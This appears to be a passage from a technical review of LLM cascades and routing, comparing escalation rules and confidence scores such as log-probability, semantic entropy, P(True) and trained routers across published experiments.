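Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, speed up cascades with an existing technique called speculative decoding. The small model drafts several tokens, for example five, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the large model gives a drafted token a lower probability than the small model did, the program may reject it. A token that the small model gave 0.70 and the large model 0.35, for example, is rejected half the time. The program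 replaces the first rejected token and starts a new draft from there. Each possible text is exactly as likely to be produced as if the large model had written it alone.

A speculative cascade keeps the drafting and checking but relaxes the test, so it can accept the small model's token even when the large model gives another token a higher probability. One rule accepts a drafted token if the large model gives it at least a set fraction of the probability it gives its most likely token. If that fraction is one half and the most likely token has a probability of 0.60, the threshold is 0.30, so a token at 0.35 is always accepted, while one at 0.20 is not. Since both models have already run, the rule can also use the large model's probabilities, which an ordinary cascade doesn't have when it decides whether to escalate.

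Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with T5-small (77 million parameters) and T5-large (800 million), after training both on each task. The table shows how many times faster than T5-large each method was when it matched T5-large's quality.

| Method | English to German | News summaries (XSum) | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade that judges the whole answer | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
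| Cascade that judges each token | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| Speculative decoding with a relaxed test | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| Speculative cascade with the rule above | 1.85 | 1.18 | 1.89 |

The whole-answer cascade was slower than the large model alone on both kinds of summary. It had to escalate so many summaries to match the large model's quality that running the small model first wasted time. The speculative cascade was faster than T5-large on all three tasks. In later tests with Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters, it matched the larger model's quality with fewer rejected tokens than the rival methods on seven of eight tasks, all except trivia questions.

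However, a speculative cascade runs the large model on every question, once for each short draft, so it mainly saves time. An ordinary cascade is still better for avoiding calls to the large model on easy questions. The speculative version also needs both models' full token probabilities over the same vocabulary, so it suits a company that runs two models from one open-weight family, but not a developer who escalates to a commercial API that returns only text.

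## Does doubt about the small model's answer mean that the larger model will do better?

A cascade can detect the small model's mistakes and still gain little, because escalation only pays when the large model gets the question right. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, ran two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters, on 250 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Their accuracy figures imply this breakdown:

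| Small model | Large model | Questions | Effect of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 71 | costs money, changes nothing |
| right | wrong | 22 | replaces a right answer with a wrong one |
| wrong | right | 50 | fixes the answer |
| wrong | wrong | 107 | costs money, answer still wrong |

A perfect detector of the small model's mistakes would escalate all 157 questions that it got wrong, and only 50 would come back right. The other 107 calls wouldn't lower accuracy, but they would be expensive. If the large model costs 12 times as much as the small one, the cascade would cost 8.5 units per question, compared with 3.4 if it escalated only the 50 questions that the large model could fix. (Both models' accuracies, 37.2% and 48.4%, seem low for grade-school maths, perhaps because the experiment limited each response to 256 tokens. If so, a higher limit would rescue some of the 107.)

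Sending a question to the larger model helps most on questions of medium difficulty, since both models tend to get the easiest questions right and the hardest wrong. But a good confidence score is lowest on the hardest questions, so a cascade that can send only a few questions to the larger model may send ones that neither model can answer.

PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, is an extreme case. In a small trial, neither Gemma model gave the right answer for 72% of the questions. Pishehvar and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the facts, so looking up facts would help more than calling a larger model. Accuracy had first appeared even lower because the marking program kept only the last sentence of each response and missed answers that came earlier. Marking the whole response raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28% and the small model's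 from 4% to 12%.

### When confidence alone is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible escalation rule for two classifiers. The cascade should escalate when

P(large model is right) − P(small model is right) > c,

where c is the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies the cost of the call. An ordinary cascade estimates only the small model's probability. This works if ranking the questions by the small model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by how little escalation would gain. Two invented questions show how the orders can differ.

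| Question | Small model's chance | Large model's chance | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

A cascade that can escalate only once would escalate B, where the small model is less confident, but escalating A would gain seven times as much.

The small model's confidence is enough to decide which questions to pass on if the large model is equally likely to be right on every question, because then only the small model's chance of being right varies. If the large model is always right, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. The price calculation in the last section gave a threshold of 0.5 by assuming that the large model is right 90% of the time on any question. If it is right on only 60% of the questions where the small model has low confidence, the threshold drops to 0.2. Confidence still ranks the questions correctly when the large model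 does worse on hard ones, as long as its chance of being right falls more slowly than the small model's.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested image classifiers in cases where the small model's doubt is a poor guide to whether the larger model will do better. In one, the second model was a specialist that had trained on every dog picture in ImageNet but only 2% or 4% of the others. The confidence rule also sent it non-dog pictures that the first model was unsure about, and it classified these badly. In another, they gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. Neither model could learn those categories, but the cascade kept sending pictures from them to the larger model. Confidence also did poorly when some categories were rare in training and common in the test, because the larger model was more accurate on the rare ones and the small model's confidence couldn't reflect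 this.

To fix this, they train a small network to predict the benefit of escalation. Its target is 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise. Its only input is the small model's probabilities, so the cascade can use it without calling the large model. The network beat plain confidence in all three settings but added little when both models were generalists trained on good labels. It can overfit, too. When the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the other pictures, the network did well on its training data but poorly on new pictures, despite having only two small hidden layers.

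### The same questions are hard for both models

Most large language models are generalists, so the main danger for a cascade is that the same questions are hard for both models. Burleigh measured this by comparing the two models on the marking decisions that the cascade passed to the larger one. The table gives each model's agreement with human markers as kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

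| Models | Decisions escalated | Small model, kept decisions | Small model, escalated decisions | Large model, escalated decisions | Large model, all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 139 | 0.831 | 0.211 | 0.471 | 0.819 |
| GPT | 990 | 0.869 | 0.502 | 0.669 | 0.770 |
| Gemini | 263 | 0.828 | 0.250 | 0.513 | 0.810 |

The large model did better than the small one on the escalated decisions in every pair, so escalation helped. But it did much worse on them than it did overall. (Kappa also depends on how often each verdict occurs, so a different mix of verdicts may explain part of the drop.)

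Many of the low-confidence decisions were hard for people too. Three experts marked each of the 2,100 decisions and split two to one on 213 of them. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.833 on the split decisions and 0.909 on the unanimous ones. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.620 on the split decisions and 0.876 on the unanimous ones. A larger model can't do much better on decisions where the experts disagree, just as it couldn't on the randomly labelled images.

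Dylan Bouchard gives a formula for the effect of shared difficulty in *Is Escalation Worth It?*. Suppose one cascade escalates the questions with the lowest scores, and another escalates the same number at random. Averaged over every possible share of questions escalated, the first cascade's advantage in accuracy is

gain = s(1 − s)(AUROC for the small model − 0.5) − l(1 − l)(AUROC for the large model − 0.5),

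where s and l are the accuracies of the small and large models. Both AUROCs use the small model's score. One measures how well it predicts whether the small model's answer is right, and the other how well it predicts whether the large model's answer is right. The factors s(1 − s) and l(1 − l) are the variances of a right-or-wrong outcome, which are largest when a model is right half the time.

The subtraction makes sense because escalating a question replaces the small model's answer with the large model's. A low score is useful when it means that the small model is probably wrong, but less so when it means that the large model is probably wrong too.

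The GSM8K experiment shows how much this matters. Pishehvar and colleagues tested the mean log-probability and semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. For the small model's answers, the AUROCs were 0.647 for log-probability and 0.871 for semantic entropy. For the large model's answers, they were 0.490 and 0.639. With accuracies of 37.2% and 48.4%, the formula gives

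log-probability: 0.234 × 0.147 − 0.250 × (−0.010) = 0.037

semantic entropy: 0.234 × 0.371 − 0.250 × 0.139 = 0.052

Semantic entropy was far better at finding the small model's mistakes, with an AUROC 0.371 above chance, compared with 0.147. But its gain over random escalation was only about 1.4 times as large (5.2 points against 3.7), because it also tended to select questions that the large model got wrong. These gains are rough estimates because they are based on 250 questions.

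Bouchard calculated the same quantities for cascades chosen from a pool of eight models. The table shows them for the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order as the mean log-probability.

| Benchmark | AUROC for the first model's answer | AUROC for the second model's answer | Gain over random escalation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.786 | 0.665 | 2.4 |
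| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.747 | 0.637 | 2.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.645 | 0.635 | 0.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.709 | 0.591 | 0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.756 | 0.666 | 1.7 |

On MATH, the score predicted the second model's mistakes almost as well as the first model's, so using it to decide when to escalate was barely better than escalating at random. This is compatible with Zenn and Geiping's finding that accuracy rises steadily with log-probability on maths problems. They measured only whether a model's probability predicts its own correctness, and a score that mostly reflects how hard the problem is can do that well.

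Bouchard then built artificial scores to isolate the effect. All had an AUROC of about 0.90 for the current model's answers, higher than that of any real score in the study in the selected two-model cascades. One version depended only on whether that model was right and on random noise. The others also reflected how many of the other seven models got the question wrong.

| Benchmark | Gain over random, no shared difficulty | Gain over random, half shared difficulty | Gain over random, as much shared difficulty as possible |
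|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 3.9 | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.2 | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3 | 2.5 | −0.1 |

On three of the benchmarks, a score that was excellent at detecting the small model's mistakes was worse than random for picking which questions to send to the larger model. AUROC for the small model's answers, the figure that most studies report, is therefore not enough by itself to show whether a score will work in a cascade.

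### Nine scores on five benchmarks

The eight models in Bouchard's pool range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used a search to pick the models and thresholds that did best on half the questions, then tested them on the other half. The experiment used about 2,000 questions per benchmark (1,055 for programming) and repeated the procedure with 50 random splits.

Five of the scores came directly from token probabilities. The other four needed training on 527 to 999 labelled questions. Two of these predicted whether the current model's answer was right, and two predicted the benefit of escalation, as Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed. In each pair, one used the five token-probability scores as inputs and the other used an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text of the question and answer.

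The table shows how many points of accuracy two-model cascades gained over the best single model that each budget could pay for.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA | MATH | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Entropy at the least certain token | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Mean margin | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
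| Lowest token probability | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean probability | 3.9 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Trained to predict correctness, from token scores | 3.9 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Trained to predict correctness, from text | 2.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Trained to predict benefit, from token scores | 3.9 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained to predict benefit, from text | 2.3 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

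On average, training helped very little, and mean entropy, which needs no labels, came within 0.1 points of the best trained score. The best trained score beat the best untrained one by 0.7 points on TriviaQA and MATH and by 0.2 on LiveCodeBench, matched it on MMLU, and trailed it by 0.4 on SimpleQA. Predicting the benefit of escalation worked better than predicting correctness, which supports Jitkrittum and colleagues' argument, but the text-based version of the benefit predictor was the worst of the nine scores on MMLU.

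The choice among the five untrained scores mattered about as much as training did. The single-token scores did best on TriviaQA and worst on the other four benchmarks. This was true even of programming, although the lowest token probability had detected Gemini 2.5 Pro's faulty programs much better than the geometric mean did in an earlier experiment. The earlier experiment measured how well each score detected mistakes, while this one measures the accuracy of a whole cascade and uses different models.

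The gains of 2.1 to 8.2 points come from a comparison that somewhat favors cascades in general. A single model often leaves part of the budget unspent because the next model up is too expensive. A cascade can spend the rest by calling the expensive model on some of the questions. With the mean entropy score, the two-model cascades spent more than the single models by an average of 35% to 60% of the budget, depending on the benchmark. Splitting the questions between two models at random could also use that money. SimpleQA had the largest gain over a single model, even though its scores were only slightly better than random at picking which questions to escalate.

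A less accurate first model can make a better cascade. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared three first models in cascades that escalated to Qwen3 235B-A22B, tuning each threshold on 250 questions and testing on another 250. Starting with Llama 3.1 405B worked much better than starting with Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4.1, even though Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's explanation is that Llama 3.1 405B was better at checking its own answers.

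### Longer cascades

Bouchard's search could also choose cascades of up to three, four or five models. Nine scores, five benchmarks and these three maximum lengths gave 135 comparisons with two-model cascades. Allowing more models did not improve average accuracy on the test questions in 118 of the comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

Overfitting explains part of this, because a longer cascade has more thresholds to fit. The score trained to predict the benefit of escalation from text suffered most, losing 4.5 points of accuracy on SimpleQA when the cascade could use up to five models. But even when Bouchard tuned and tested the mean entropy score on the same questions, so that overfitting couldn't reduce the gain, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

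The results with artificial scores suggest that shared difficulty is the larger obstacle. Adding a third model raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points on every benchmark except LiveCodeBench when the scores contained no information about shared difficulty, but slightly lowered it on all five benchmarks when they contained as much as possible. The questions that reach the second model already look hard. If its score mostly reflects that same difficulty, the score will do little to distinguish between them, and the third model will also get many of the questions it receives wrong.

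Two models are a sensible default, but a third could be worthwhile at a particular budget without these averages showing it. Anyone who already has several models can check this with the labelled questions used to set the thresholds.

### Controls that catch a misleading score

Difficulty can also make a score look more informative than it is. If a score only reflects how long or complicated a question looks, a program could get the same information from the question's text without running a model. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore compare every score with a baseline that ranks questions by a simple measure of difficulty.

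On GSM8K, the baseline was the number of lines of calculation in the reference solution. A working system wouldn't have that solution, so beating this baseline is a demanding test. The table gives the AUROC of each score for three different targets.

| What the score has to predict | Mean log-probability | Semantic entropy, ten samples | Difficulty baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model is wrong | 0.647 | 0.871 | 0.649 |
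| The small model is wrong and the large one right | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.522 |
| The large model is wrong | 0.490 | 0.639 | 0.633 |

How well a measure performs can depend considerably on what it is used to predict. Semantic entropy looks excellent at predicting the small model's mistakes but only fair at predicting which of them escalation would fix. Log-probability has the same modest AUROC for both. That is no better than the difficulty baseline at finding the small model's mistakes, but it is better at finding the fixable ones, where the baseline is close to chance.

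The baseline does badly there because it ranks the hardest questions first, while escalation helps most on questions of medium difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore add a second version, which scores each question by how often the target was true for other questions of similar difficulty. They recommend comparing a score with the better of the two versions. On GSM8K, the second version had an AUROC of only 0.499 for fixable mistakes, so semantic entropy beat both versions.

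The result for the small model's mistakes held in a second sample of 150 GSM8K problems, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.863. For fixable mistakes, the AUROC fell to 0.648, though the confidence intervals of the two samples overlap.

On synthetic arithmetic, semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes well, but no better than a rule based on the question's difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues generated 96 chains of sums and defined difficulty as the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a simple text search can find from the question. In two runs, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 for predicting the small model's mistakes, and the difficulty rule had 0.839 and 0.830. The two runs used the same questions and models, so the change of 0.037 in semantic entropy's AUROC came only from drawing new samples. The researchers treat differences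 below about 0.04 as noise. By that standard the two methods tied, even though semantic entropy used ten samples per question.

On the same questions, the mean log-probability had AUROCs of 0.431 and 0.433, so the small model tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong, though each confidence interval includes 0.5. Pishehvar and colleagues point out that the AUROC was below 0.5 in four measurements, but these used the same 96 questions, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests.

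They suggest that the model wrote out more steps for harder sums, and that the extra connecting text was highly predictable and raised the average log-probability. They didn't test this, but it fits the earlier experiment in which counting "1, 2, 3" lowered the average uncertainty of a reasoning trace. In a pilot with only 15 questions, log-probability had appeared to work very well, with an AUROC of 0.857.

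Another control, oracle headroom, measures how much a perfect escalation rule could gain over always calling the large model. Such a rule would use both models' results to escalate only when that fixes the answer, so it would beat the large model on exactly the questions that only the small model gets right. On GSM8K, these were the 22 questions in the opening table, for a headroom of 8.8 points. On the synthetic sums, there were only two, for a headroom of 2.1 points. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend measuring headroom first and skipping the full experiment if the headroom is small.

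That advice is too strict for a cascade meant to save money, because headroom measures only whether a cascade can be more accurate than the large model. On the synthetic sums, a perfect rule could match the large model's accuracy while escalating only 28 of the 96 questions. Even on PopQA, where the trial found no headroom, it would need to escalate only about 16%.

### Ten samples or five

Semantic entropy did improve the GSM8K cascade. When the cascade escalated 56% of the questions, it answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone and 43.5% for random escalation at the same rate. The cascade beat the large model because it kept most of the small model's correct answers to questions the large model would have gotten wrong.

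The reported rates imply that the cascade escalated 141 questions. The large model corrected 45 wrong answers and replaced 6 right answers with wrong ones. Both models were right on another 13 questions and wrong on the remaining 77. The cascade therefore escalated 45 of the 50 questions that the large model could fix, but more than half of its calls to the large model produced a second wrong answer.

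The cascade also used more compute than sending every question to the large model. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate from the number of parameters that the large model needs 12 times as much compute per answer as the small one. If one answer from the small model is one unit, ten samples and an escalation rate of 56% take 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for the large model alone. Changing the threshold can't remove the 10 units for sampling, because the cascade draws the samples before it decides whether to escalate.

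Five samples were enough. In a separate set of runs on the same 250 questions, semantic entropy detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.791 using three samples, 0.865 using five and 0.862 using ten. The table shows some of the resulting cascades, including two that combined semantic entropy with the mean log-probability.

| Samples | Score | Escalated | Cost per question | Accuracy |
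|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | none | all | 12.0 | 48.4% |
| 10 | semantic entropy | 55% | 16.6 | 51.2% |
| 5 | semantic entropy | 55% | 11.6 | 52.0% |
| 5 | combined | 40% | 9.8 | 50.8% |
| 3 | combined | 70% | 11.4 | 50.0% |

The cheapest of these saves 18% compared with the large model alone. Its 2.4-point lead in accuracy amounts to only six questions, and the researchers chose the best settings using the same questions they tested on, so the lead may not hold on new ones. The saving depends on the 12-to-1 cost ratio, which real prices may not match.

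Pishehvar and colleagues also tried to avoid sampling by looking up past results. They ran both models on 150 GSM8K problems in advance, then predicted the outcome for each new problem from the results on the problems with the most similar embeddings. This method cost about 6.8 units per question at the same escalation rate. Once the cost of the advance runs is included, it becomes cheaper than always calling the large model after about 635 questions. But its AUROC for predicting the small model's mistakes was only 0.607.

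The lookup had seemed far better on the synthetic sums, where it predicted the large model's successes with an AUROC of 0.908. Before running it on GSM8K, the researchers found that sums with similar embeddings nearly always had similar difficulty, so the method was mostly looking up difficulty. They correctly predicted that it would fail on GSM8K, where the AUROC was 0.518.

In a separate experiment, they trained a probe on the small model's internal activations to predict when escalating a question would fix the answer. Combining the probe with semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.895, but the test set had only 26 questions.

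These experiments did not test the cascade that would use the fewest units, which draws one answer and scores it by its mean log-probability. At an escalation rate of 55%, it would use 1 + 0.55 × 12 = 7.6 units. With the 9.8 units that the best five-sample cascade used, it could escalate 73% of the questions. But it would lose the benefit of taking the most common of several answers, which raised the small model's own accuracy from 31.2% with three samples to 39.2% with ten. The log-probability results above come from answers chosen this way, so they may not carry over to a single answer.

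## How does it compare with asking the model, sampling it again or training a router?

Once a cheap model has written an answer, calculating the answer's mean log-probability takes almost no extra computation. Asking the model whether it is right takes another call, sampling it again takes several more answers, and training a router takes a set of labelled questions.

| Method | Extra work per question | Token probabilities needed? | Labelled training data needed? |
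|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | almost none | yes | no |
| P(True) | one short call | yes | no |
| Confidence stated in words | a few more tokens | no | no |
| Agreement among samples | often five to ten more answers | no | no |
| Trained router | processing the question's text | no | yes |

### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" as the next token when asked whether its own answer is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues proposed it in their 2022 study of base models. The model first answers the question, then gets a second prompt containing the question and its answer to judge.

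Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, with other tokens sharing the rest. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the raw probability of "True", 0.60. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which gives 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

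P(True) avoids the problem of competing paraphrases, because a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" can still give "True" a probability near 1 for either. But the same model writes and judges the answer, so its gaps and misconceptions affect both steps. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tended to judge their own answers plausible. Showing a model several of its other answers first improved its judgement. Worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration, not ranking.

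Yeom and colleagues tested P(True) on ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with questions and instructions in six languages. Its average AUROC was 0.822 on TriviaQA and 0.691 on a multilingual version of MMLU. It was poorly calibrated, with average errors of 0.27 to 0.37 across three question sets. The language of the judging instruction changed the average AUROC by at most 0.02, but it could greatly change the score of a single answer. One correct French answer scored 1.00 with the instruction in English or French, and below 0.001 with it in Chinese or Hindi.

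A program can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* does this by showing the model its answer and asking for a score from 0 to 100. This works with any API, including those that don't return token probabilities. However, models tend to reuse a few round numbers, which limits the choice of thresholds, as it did for Burleigh's Gemini cascade.

Stated confidence may also depend only weakly on the answer. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and had them write only the probability that it was correct. On average, the models gave the reference answer a probability 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same probability in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher one in 22%.

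### Sampling the model again

A third approach asks the model the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. Suppose ten samples for the capital of Australia contain "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. If only identical text counts as agreement, the most common answer gets 40%, although 60% of the samples name Canberra.

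Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect arbitrary errors, groups the answers by meaning first. A smaller language model compares answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The program then computes the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90

Treating the two wordings of "Canberra" as different answers would give an entropy of 1.28. If all ten samples had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0. This version only counts answers, so it works without token probabilities. If they are available, a program can instead add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1, as *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes.

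For short factual answers, much of this information may already be in the first token. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. Their score is the entropy of the answer's 100 most likely first tokens, rescaled so that 1 means certainty. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA |
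|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |
| Agreement with ten samples, exact text | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Agreement with ten samples, by meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| First-token entropy | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |

First-token entropy clearly beat agreement in meaning among sampled answers in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. The other three were too close to say which was better. Combining the two measures raised AUROC by an average of only 0.021 over first-token entropy alone. Grouping answers by meaning was barely better than comparing their exact text, presumably because the answers were so short.

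Gabriel and Wang didn't test mean log-probability or P(True), so their result doesn't show that a first-token score is the best low-compute option. A first-token score can also miss uncertainty about later tokens. A model may give "George" a probability close to 1, then split the probability of the next word between "Eliot" and "Sand".

The case for sampling is stronger when an answer involves several steps, since solutions can be worded differently and still reach the same result. On grade-school maths, semantic entropy was far better than mean log-probability at detecting a small model's mistakes, but drawing ten samples cost nearly as much as one call to the large model.

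More consistent models aren't necessarily more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from the GPT-4.1 family for a graduate computer science course. They sampled 50 answers to each question, and the questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science) and AIME (competition maths).

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of GPQA questions, counting repeats by different people separately. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement on only 62% of the same questions, but its majority answers were slightly more accurate overall (52% correct, against 48% for GPT-4.1). Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from a bias toward particular option positions.

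Ding also compared three measures, agreement, stated confidence and P(True), for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the confidence intervals were far too wide to tell which measure was best.

### Predicting success from the question

A router predicts, before the cheap model writes anything, whether that model will answer correctly. To build a simple router, a developer runs the cheap model on perhaps 1,000 questions and labels each answer as right or wrong. The developer then trains a classifier, such as logistic regression, on embeddings of the questions' text to estimate the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly.

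The survey by Moslem and Kelleher covers more elaborate routers, including ones built from text classifiers, matrix factorisation and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Some are trained on records of which models answered which questions correctly, and others on preferences between answers.

A router can also use the cheap model's internal activations after it has processed the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on these activations to predict success, then used them to choose among five models and reasoning settings. On GSM8K, the probes reached 94.1% accuracy for $0.43. A router trained on past results reached the same accuracy but cost $2.01, because it sent 78% of the questions to the setting with the most reasoning. Probes need labelled answers for training, and they suit only open-weight models because they require access to the model's internals.

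### Log-probability against a trained router

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compares a trained router with several scores that need no training, including mean log-probability. The small models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the strong model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each small model answered 931 to 999 questions from MMLU-Pro and 500 from TriviaQA.

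The router was a logistic regression on question embeddings, trained separately for each model on about 1,000 other MMLU-Pro questions. Nguyen also asked each model whether it was confident it could answer, and read the probability of "yes". Unlike with P(True), the model judges the question before it has an answer. Another score measured the word overlap between two answers to the same question. The table shows each score's AUROC on MMLU-Pro and the average time it took, which varied by model.

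| Score | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 | 1.5 to 4.8 s |
| Router | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.676 | under 0.001 s |
| Asking in advance | 0.562 | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.5 to 0.8 s |
| Overlap of two answers | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.604 | 0.5 to 2.9 s |

Log-probability was clearly better than the router for Qwen and about as good for the other two models. A second router, which also used the question's similarity to a store of known facts, scored 0.644 to 0.676.

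The times for log-probability include writing the answer, a wait that the router avoids when it sends a question straight to the strong model. (The times may not be strictly comparable. Comparing two answers somehow took less time than scoring one.)

The gap was much larger on TriviaQA. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.828 for Qwen, 0.800 for Llama and 0.717 for Mistral. The router, still trained only on MMLU-Pro, fell to 0.564, 0.512 and 0.562, not much better than guessing. (Nguyen's abstract gives the highest log-probability figure as 0.833, but 0.828 matches the reported average of 0.782.)

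Nguyen's explanation is that the router had learned which regions of MMLU-Pro were easy, and TriviaQA questions lie elsewhere in the embedding space. Log-probability doesn't depend on learning which regions are easy. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) also found that routers performed poorly on unfamiliar questions. None of the routers tested beat using the best single model for every question when cost was apparently ignored.

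Nguyen then simulated a cascade on MMLU-Pro that escalated the answers with the lowest log-probabilities. The last column gives the calculated result of escalating the same share of questions at random.

| Share escalated | Accuracy, using log-probability | Accuracy, escalating at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
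| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the strong model, which would raise accuracy whichever questions it received. The score itself adds 0.9 to 4.0 points. It is most useful for finding answers that don't need escalation. Each of the first four steps in the table adds 9.0 to 10.5 points, but escalating the final 20% of questions, where the cheap model was most confident, adds only 4.6.

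### How strong is the case against routers?

A router trained on 1,000 labelled examples scored 0.662 for Llama, compared with 0.650 for log-probability, although Nguyen concludes that the router "never exceeds" log-probability. Three more router results beat log-probability in a separate experiment that varied the number of training questions.

| Training questions | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
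| 25 | 0.757 | 0.624 | 0.484 |
| 100 | 0.609 | 0.692 | 0.671 |
| 250 | 0.654 | 0.681 | 0.566 |
| about 1,000 | 0.620 | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| Log-probability, no training | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 |

The router's 0.757 for Qwen is probably luck, because it did much worse with more data. But the scores vary so much that it's hard to conclude much from any one of them. Even with about 1,000 training questions, the router scored 0.620 for Qwen here and 0.664 in the main comparison, and Nguyen doesn't explain the difference. It is fairer to call the result on familiar questions a tie than a win for log-probability.

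The router was also simple. Nguyen modelled it on RouteLLM, a well-known system, but the original uses preference data and more flexible models. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the best routers would compare.

Moving from MMLU-Pro to TriviaQA is also a harsh test for the router, because the format changes from ten options to a short written answer. Adding a few hundred TriviaQA questions to the training data might have helped it considerably. The test was easier for log-probability than a real cascade would be, because AUROC doesn't require a threshold. A cascade using a threshold chosen on MMLU-Pro could escalate far too many or too few TriviaQA questions, even if the score ranks them well.

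Some of the answers may also have been marked wrongly. A program looked for the chosen letter in each MMLU-Pro answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 marked the answers where the program failed, which were 74% of Qwen's, 76% of Llama's and 97% of Mistral's. In a check of 100 answers, Opus and Sonnet disagreed on 13%. Nguyen argues that such errors shouldn't affect comparisons between scores, but this is true only if the errors are unrelated to the scores.

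Yeom and colleagues found that their judge, a 14-billion-parameter open model, accepted 66.0% of a sample of multiple-choice answers, while human reviewers accepted only 37.9%. Opus is much stronger and may judge better. But if a judge tends to accept fluent wrong answers, log-probability will seem to predict correctness better than it does, because fluent text tends to have high token probabilities. The TriviaQA result is less vulnerable to this problem because a program marked those answers by matching text.

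Despite these problems, log-probability is a sensible starting point for a cascade that has no labelled data or whose questions change often. A router makes more sense when the questions are stable and the system has to choose a model before the cheap one answers.

Combining the scores doesn't always help. For Qwen, a plain average of all the scores had an AUROC of 0.523, compared with 0.714 for log-probability alone, because the weak scores diluted the strong one.

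### When a second look helps

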